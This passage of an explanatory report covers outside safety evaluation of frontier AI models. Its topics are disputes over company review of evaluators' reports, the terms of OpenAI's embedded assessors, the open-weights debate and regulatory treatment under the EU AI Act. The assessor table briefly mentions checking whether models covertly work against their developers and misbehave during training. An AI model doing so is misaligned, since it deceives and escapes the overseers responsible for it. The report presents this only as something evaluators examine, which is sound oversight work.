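The coalition includes METR and AVERI, which carry out or help organise such work, so it has an interest in the terms. Its members would also suffer damage to their reputations if a company used them to approve an unsafe model.

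Four days later OpenAI set out its own principles for outside assessors. They include time for the company to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers usually allow this for software flaws. The delay makes more sense for a vulnerability, which attackers could exploit, than for a finding that managers ignored a warning, for example.

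### The dispute over publication

In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them might carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another source said that the information companies value most can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

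According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

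In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. OpenAI may have changed this practice since then.

In an earlier case, METR (2025) examined how OpenAI tested the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company published. OpenAI reviewed the report and asked METR to delete a reference to an unpublished draft. METR did so but did not change its conclusions. The same was true of its report on GPT-5. These two cases suggest that publication review need not distort findings, although they cannot show what an evaluator left out of a first draft because it expected objections.

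### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
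| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site; one public report |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the conditions. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning, some internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. It controls its own report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public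 information.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds a serious fault in one. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management would know about the fault.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing something an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the deal. It lets readers give less credence to a heavily redacted conclusion, but they still have to take the missing evidence on trust, much as the public did before the audit.

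Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had fired, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

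Anthropic's programme raises a different concern because Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law sets rules for those auditors' independence. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should require outside testing and embedded evaluators.

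### Should developers publish the weights?

Supporters of publishing models say it allows audits that nobody can control, because anyone can examine the model without signing a confidentiality agreement and no company can edit the report. A joint statement organised by Mozilla in October 2023 argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case in July 2024, when the company published Llama 3.1. Meta also had a commercial reason to publish, because it wanted developers to build on its models.

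Those who favour restriction answer that publishing a model also gives it to people who will remove its safeguards, and that developers cannot recall copies. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that, for some highly capable models, these risks may outweigh the benefits of publication. They suggested that releasing a model in stages and giving selected researchers deeper access, among other methods, could provide many of the same benefits. Companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial interest in this position.

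The two sides disagree most about whether chosen reviewers can replace public review. The case for restriction depends on reviewers being independent and free to report what they find. The dispute at OpenAI and Anthropic is evidence that companies will not readily grant reviewers that freedom and independence. This strengthens the argument for openness, but publication remains just as risky.

#### The NTIA's advice and what followed

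In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights for the time being. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger open models add beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, including through outside research and audits, compare it with agreed thresholds, and act if the risks grew.

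In January 2025, President Biden's administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Its AI Action Plan in July moved federal policy from monitoring open models to encouraging companies to publish them. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month.

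Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence can skip some of the documentation that others must prepare. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must still evaluate them and deal with the risks they find, even though publication makes the models easier for others to audit.

### Would a cryptographic proof count?

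Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice lists a zero-knowledge proof as a way to show that a model complies, and the White House accord does not specify what evidence an auditor needs. However, the EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity encourages governments to use zero-knowledge proofs in official digital wallets.

Under the AI Act, a provider that follows neither the code nor an official European standard can show compliance by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. One such means could be a proof that the provider's committed model met an agreed limit on a test. Even with such a proof, the Commission would have to decide whether the test was good, and it could examine the model under Article 92.

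A proof would not have satisfied the court in the Dun & Bradstreet case either, because the authority must see the disputed information itself. But if the insurer explained a decision to a patient, a proof of inference could at least show that the decision came from the committed model.

Sealed hardware fits the existing rules better. The code lists attested enclaves as one way to protect weights while a model is running, and it allows evaluators to use hardware the developer provides. An enclave audit like the Gemini pilots could therefore probably count as an outside evaluation, as long as the evaluators were qualified and independent and could run the tests the code requires.
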